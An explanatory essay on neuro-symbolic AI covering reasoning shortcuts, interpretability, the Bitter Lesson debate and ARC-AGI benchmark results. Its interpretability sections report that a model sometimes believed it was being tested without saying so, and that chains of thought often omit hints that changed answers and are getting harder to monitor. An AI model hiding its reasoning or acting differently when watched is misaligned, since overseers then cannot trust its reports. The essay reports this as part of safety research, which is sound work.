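If the shortcuts cannot be removed, the system can at least express uncertainty about the affected symbols, but this is difficult. Suppose the images show a 1 and a 0, and the label is "different". A system that expressed the uncertainty correctly would give a probability of 0.5 each to "1, 0" and "0, 1". A network that treats the two images as independent can only give each digit a probability of 0.5 for each image. All four combinations then have a probability of 0.25, so "different" has a probability of only 0.5, although it is certain under both the correct reading and the swapped one.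 Training therefore pushes such a network towards full confidence in one of the two readings, which may be the wrong one.

A method called BEARS addresses this by training several networks and encouraging them to find different solutions. The networks agree where only one reading works, but where they disagree, as they would about pedestrians and red lights, their average shows low confidence. Five to ten networks are usually enough, though this still multiplies the compute needed for training. The shortcuts remain, but people know which symbols to distrust and can focus their labelling on those.

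Systems that learn the rules as well as the symbols have even more ways to reach a right answer for the wrong reasons, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong symbol. In these systems, concept labels can make the symbols accurate without making the learned rule correct.

### Readable in principle

Even when every symbol means what it should, a person may not be able to follow the reasoning. Marra and colleagues call neuro-symbolic systems interpretable by design only if their symbolic reasoning is of limited complexity. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines. At ten seconds per line, reading it would take almost 24 years of full-time work. A proof checker can verify the proof without anyone reading it, but it does not explain why the hypothesis is true.

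A large rule base is a slightly different case, because a person usually only needs to read the part that produced one conclusion. A person can follow a hundred-step argument from Cyc, but can't realistically predict what its tens of millions of assertions will imply for a new question. Similarly, XCON's engineers could read each of its rules but struggled to change the program as a whole.

Probabilities make explanations longer still. An exact system that adds two ten-digit numbers considers every reading of the digits that gives the same total, and there can be up to ten billion of them. It can show the user the most probable reading, which is often good enough but only summarizes the calculation. The compiled circuit that DeepProbLog evaluates is no easier to read. For adding two three-digit numbers, it has over a million nodes.

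### Reading a neural network directly

Researchers have also tried to interpret neural networks themselves. One approach breaks a network's internal activity into features and traces how they produce an answer. Each feature is a direction in the space of activity that stands for something recognisable. A space with $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. LLMs seem to use this to store far more concepts than they have dimensions. Yang concludes that forcing every direction to have a single clear meaning would greatly reduce what a network can represent.

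Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's did so in 2025 (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*), and Anthropic's did so over the following year. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes Anthropic's shift towards work that can help with AI safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

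One of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two copies of the LLM under study. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the LLM into a text description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped show that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not write this down.

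The method has a weakness much like a reasoning shortcut. Training rewards descriptions, true or not, that allow the numbers to be recovered. If the first copy always wrote "red light" for "pedestrian", and the second always translated it back, the reward would be the same. This is less likely because both copies start as an LLM that already uses words in their ordinary sense, and because the researchers confirmed their main findings with other methods.

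A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, uses a single matrix for each layer to turn the layer's activity into words. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that more reliably brings out the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. The words are something like the symbols of a neuro-symbolic system, but they are estimates, and no fixed rule connects them to the answer. According to Yang, using such tools to correct a model is much less reliable than using them to read it.

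### Whether a chain of thought shows the computation

An LLM's chain of thought looks like the trace of a logic program, but its steps need not be what produced the answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 percent.

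Newer models may differ, and a model can easily leave a hint on a multiple-choice question out of its chain of thought. On a long calculation, a model often needs the written steps because it cannot do all the work internally, and its chain of thought is then much more informative. This depends on how much the model can do without writing, however, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

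If an LLM writes a program and a solver runs it, the program produces the answer, and changing a line changes the result predictably. But we still can't see why the LLM wrote that line. In the house puzzle, the solver's trace would show exactly what follows from `blonde < Peter`, but someone would have to compare the line with the original clue to notice that it is reversed.

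## Whether larger neural networks make the symbolic part unnecessary

Adding a symbolic component to a neural network takes extra work, such as writing rules, designing a formal language or making inference fast enough for training. That work would be wasted if a larger network could soon do the same task alone. The best-known argument for expecting this comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

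### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. But researchers tend to work as though the amount of computation were fixed, so they try to improve programs by building in what they know about the subject. This helps at first but later reaches a limit, and general methods that can use the extra computation overtake programs built this way.

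Sutton gives four examples:

| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Their understanding of the game's structure | Deep search, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge meant to reduce the need for search | Large-scale search, with learning from self-play |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, and later deep learning |
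| Computer vision | Edges and simple geometric shapes | Neural networks that learn their own features |

Researchers could combine the two approaches in principle, but Sutton thinks they compete in practice. Time spent on one is not spent on the other, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale up.

XCON and Cyc fit this pattern well, but four examples that Sutton picked in hindsight can't show that it always holds. The vision example also doesn't fit perfectly. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. People built this in because they knew that a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right.

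### What won in chess and Go

Sutton names learning and search as two methods that scale well with computation. Solvers and logic programs also search. A chess program applies exact rules to generate the legal moves, then the replies to each move, and so on. According to Sutton, learning did not play a big role in the 1997 program. Today's best chess program, Stockfish, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). AlphaGo also searched through moves. In both games, programs dropped hand-written advice about which moves are good but kept the rules and the search.

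DeepMind's MuZero (2019) replaced the rules of a game with its own learned model of how the game unfolds. It matched AlphaZero, which had the rules, but still needed to search using that model.

The lesson therefore distinguishes knowledge that people write down from methods that improve with more computation, rather than symbols from neural networks. Cyc's millions of assertions are the kind of knowledge Sutton warns against. Lean's kernel contains the rules of logic but nothing about any particular theorem, and AlphaProof, which searches for proofs and learns from the ones it finds, is close to what Sutton recommends. The argument is much stronger against systems like DeepProbLog, where people write the rules for each task.

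Sutton draws a broader conclusion, telling Nature in an article that Scientific American reprinted that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." But the symbolic element need not be manually crafted, since an LLM can now write the program that an interpreter runs.

### Whether LLMs confirm the lesson

People often cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to expect that larger LLMs will be enough. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge. Sutton's essay supports the soft reading, but LLMs are an awkward example of it because they learn from text that people wrote.

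Sutton agrees that LLMs are a mixed case. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, he said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he repeated the point in a lecture at MIT and also described his own architecture, OaK, in which an agent sets its own subproblems and forms its own abstractions while in use. He has no large-scale examples yet, because the method needs networks that keep learning without forgetting, and nobody can reliably build them.

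Rich Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", does not believe that larger LLMs alone are enough. He objects that LLMs, like hand-written rules, take their knowledge from people.

He also objects to synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program generates. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls it a big mistake, because a small program can only generate a small world that differs from the real one. This is a fair worry about robots, because friction and wear are hard to simulate, but it is weaker in mathematics, where a symbolic program can generate any number of statements that are certainly true. AlphaGeometry learned from such data. Sutton himself told Patel that mathematics differs from the physical world, because the consequences of assumptions can be computed, while facts about the world have to come from experience.

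### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus, whose 1998 argument about untrained weights is described above, thinks that the leading companies have already adopted neuro-symbolic AI without saying so. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he points to Code Interpreter, a tool OpenAI introduced in 2023 that lets an LLM write and run Python programs. Python is a symbolic system because it applies exact rules to explicit symbols. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that progress was not coming from "people putting programs inside". Marcus replies that Code Interpreter does put programs inside.

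Marcus's best evidence is a comparison of the same model with and without tools. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, improved less and less with more training computation but improved a lot with tools. The tools in such tests often include web search, which is not symbolic reasoning, so the gain may not all come from running code. Marcus also cites work in which LLMs that were not allowed to use code failed at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, and later work in which models did much better by writing a program. The house puzzles in the section on solvers showed the same effect.

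In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code is better because it is neuro-symbolic, not because of scaling. He bases this on a 3,167-line component he found in its leaked source code, which is largely one big if-then structure with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting.

The leaked code does not establish that. To separate the effect of the model from that of the software, someone would have to run the same software with a weaker model and the same model without the software, and Marcus reports neither test. If-then code also surrounds every neural network. For example, the 74-line program that trains the textbook's digit reader has loops and conditions, but people don't call it neuro-symbolic.

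His point about running code is stronger, but it is compatible with Sutton's argument. A Python interpreter contains no knowledge about house puzzles or the Tower of Hanoi. The LLM writes the program for each problem, and a larger LLM usually writes a better one. Hinton's phrase was about people putting programs inside, but here the network writes the program. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls the neuro-symbolic approach a starting point, not a panacea.

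### Strict and broad definitions

Part of the dispute is about what "neuro-symbolic" means. De Smet and De Raedt require a principled integration of learning and logical reasoning, and they describe this strict definition as the dominant view in the field's own journal and conference. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles discussed below, uses a broad definition. In a remark that Marcus quotes, he says that combining an LLM with a code interpreter is obviously neuro-symbolic, and that AlphaGo was too. Hamilton and colleagues apply the term just as broadly to IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 with a large collection of different techniques. The definition used by Mättas and colleagues, whose test for tools appeared in the first section, is in between.

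The table applies these definitions to four systems.

| System | De Smet and De Raedt | Mättas and colleagues | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM that reasons only in text | No | No | No |
| An LLM inside hand-written if-then software | No | Probably not | Yes |
| An LLM that writes Python and runs it | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| DeepProbLog | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether larger networks have made the symbolic part unnecessary depends partly on how neuro-symbolic AI is defined. Companies keep giving their largest models interpreters and proof checkers, so the symbolic part is clearly still needed if the definition is broad enough to include these tools. Under the strict definition, most of the progress in AI since 2020 has happened without neuro-symbolic methods. To measure how much a symbolic component still adds as networks improve, researchers need a test that has stayed in use throughout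 that improvement.

### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI, which Chollet introduced in 2019, is a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. For example, every shape might fall to the bottom, or the largest shape might take the colour of the smallest. The puzzles use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement and counting, but each has its own rule, so nobody can write the rules in advance, as one can for addition. Each puzzle also has too few examples to train a network from scratch. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of the first version scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual contest.

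The first methods that worked at all were symbolic. A person writes a library of operations on grids, such as rotating, cropping and recolouring, and a program tries combinations until one reproduces all the examples. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles this way. The number of sequences to search limits the method. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 sequences of two and 100 million of four.

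ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, tests this limit. It leaves out puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The table shows some results in date order.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Search over hand-written operations | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% |
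| May 2025 | o3, an LLM from OpenAI | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% |
| December 2025 | Best contest entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% (standard), 99.9% (adapted) |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% (standard), 100% (adapted) |
| December 2026 | Best contest entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |

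Chollet and colleagues reported the o3 score, and the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the contest, published the scores from December 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the figures for GPT-6 Astra, and Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest contest result.

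The scores of OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3 to 95.8 percent in 18 months. Nobody wrote a library of grid operations for the models, so the improvement strongly supports Sutton's general claim. But it is evidence against symbolic components only if the models did not use any.

The two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from different harnesses, meaning the software around the model. ARC Prize defines the standard harness as one that gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The adapted harness uses the developer's own memory features, such as preserving the model's reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations. Neither definition mentions running code, which suggests but does not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra played the games without an interpreter, and that the gap of about 30 points comes from better memory rather than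 symbolic reasoning.

The notes look symbolic. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quotes ARC Prize's finding that the model builds a compact symbolic description of each game, recording the lengths of mechanisms, the orientation of a hub and what each control does. He calls this extraordinarily vindicating. But the network both writes and reads the notes, as with a chain of thought, and no outside program applies them according to fixed rules, so by most definitions GPT-6 Astra is still a purely neural system here. The finding fits better with Fodor and Pylyshyn's fallback claim that a network which reasons systematically does so by implementing symbols.

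An interpreter may help smaller models more. Tufa Labs, the team that won a mid-2026 prize for ARC-AGI-3, used a small open LLM that treats each game as a programming problem. According to ARC Prize, the system turns the game's state into Python variables, and the LLM reasons, runs code, makes a move and looks at the result. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent, about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness. The comparison is rough, since the contest may have used different games and the team may have changed its method after the summer.

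### A purely symbolic solver

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger studied how far a program could get on ARC-AGI-2 without any neural network. Their system, AlexNot, searches for the program that compresses the examples best, meaning the one with the lowest total of length and errors.

Suppose a puzzle has three example outputs, each a grid of 10 by 10 cells in ten possible colours. Writing them out cell by cell takes about 1,000 bits. A program that means "mirror the grid" might take 20 bits. If it gets five cells wrong, each correction takes about 12 bits to specify the cell and its correct colour, which brings the total to 80 bits. A longer program that also gets those five cells right is better only if it adds fewer than 60 bits. Preferring the shortest total discourages programs that merely memorise the examples.

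AlexNot finds candidate programs by evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters the best ones so far and keeps the improvements. Hand-written detectors for patterns such as movement and counting guide the search. A person can read every program it produces.

It solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33 percent) at a cost of about $0.000035 each. Case and Danger estimate that this is more than 5,000 times cheaper than the top three entries in the 2025 contest. But the contest entries were scored on hidden puzzles, whereas anyone can look at the public ones while designing a program. To reduce the risk of programs being tailored to puzzles their designers have seen, the contest's organisers accept record scores only on puzzles that are not public.

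Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest with 24 percent, and reached 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. The two scores may come from different sets of hidden puzzles, so the difference of about 7 points is only a rough measure of what AlexNot added. If most of that gain is real, the two systems solve partly different puzzles, as people hope the parts of a hybrid will.

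A year later, this is no longer close to the best result, and the contest's winning entry in December 2026 scored almost three times as much. Case and Danger, who do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI, show that a hand-built program with no training can very cheaply match the best contest entries of one year before, and that larger neural systems then move far beyond it. Sutton's account predicts both results.

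### The field's own record

Hamilton and colleagues counted how many of the five aims described in the first section neuro-symbolic systems for language had met by 2022. Systems that reasoned explicitly, using rules or logic, met 37.8 percent of them, while systems that reasoned implicitly, inside the network, met 29.4 percent. Systems that compiled logic into the network met the most aims, and the type of network made no clear difference.

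Both figures are low, but that does not always mean the systems failed, because a study that tests a system on one dataset can't show that it transfers to another. The advantage of explicit reasoning is also modest. All of these systems predate the LLMs that a hybrid now has to beat.

Later surveys find mixed results. *A Task-Directed Survey in the Black-Box Models Era* (Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro, 2025) started from 172 papers on language and vision. It excluded artificial tasks from its comparisons because researchers often design them to suit the method being tested. On the remaining benchmarks, one hybrid, which learns rules for finding relations between people, places and organisations in long documents, clearly beat a purely neural system on one dataset and matched it on others. A hybrid for checking factual claims was notably less accurate than its neural competitor, partly because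 it had few training examples, and one for detecting misinformation in posts with images scored a few points below its competitor. Both of these lower-scoring hybrids gave better explanations than their competitors.

Mättas and colleagues surveyed research up to mid-2026 and found 152 papers with usable evidence. They tie every comparison to a particular task, dataset and measure, because results from different areas are hard to compare. They also record recurring drawbacks, including extra computation and guarantees that cover only part of a system.

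Scientific American reports that in a 2025 poll of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a vast majority said that neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and most thought that symbolic AI would have to play a large part. The poll measured opinion and was taken before the results of 2026.

### Where a hybrid still adds something

At a 2026 workshop of the CNRS, the French national research organisation, Marra and colleagues discussed what neuro-symbolic research should aim for now that neural models are so strong. They note that symbolic tools are already central to building and running the leading models. Beyond that, they see the most promise in efficiency, constraints, certification and meaningful explanations. They doubt that universities can compete with companies on building the next big application, because companies have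 far more data and computing power.

Larger networks weaken the case for symbolic methods more in some of these four areas than in others. Falling prices weaken the efficiency argument, but only slowly for tasks that come up very often. A million puzzles a day would cost $200,000 with the neural system that won the 2025 contest and $35 with AlexNot. But AlexNot solves only about 13 percent of them, so even if it could always tell which ones it had solved, sending the rest to the neural system would cut the bill by only 13 percent. A cheap symbolic program is worth using when it can handle most of the work, as on Chen's Raspberry Pi.

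Constraints and certification depend much less on the size of the network. The self-driving network described earlier proposed a forbidden action about every three hours. If it became ten times as reliable, it would still propose one about once a day, and making the network larger would not prove that it never will. A shield blocks the action in either case if its information is right. Similarly, people can trust 17 million lines of Lean proofs regardless of which model wrote them.

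Marra and colleagues think an explanation may be optional where people already have good reason to trust a model, but they consider explanations useful for finding out why a model failed and for deciding when to rely on it.

They also describe an unsolved problem that grows with every tool developers attach to an LLM. A proof checker can guarantee that a proof is correct, and a shield can guarantee a braking distance, but the complete system also includes a neural network, several other tools and the software connecting them. Researchers do not yet have a general way to tell when guarantees about the parts extend to the whole system.
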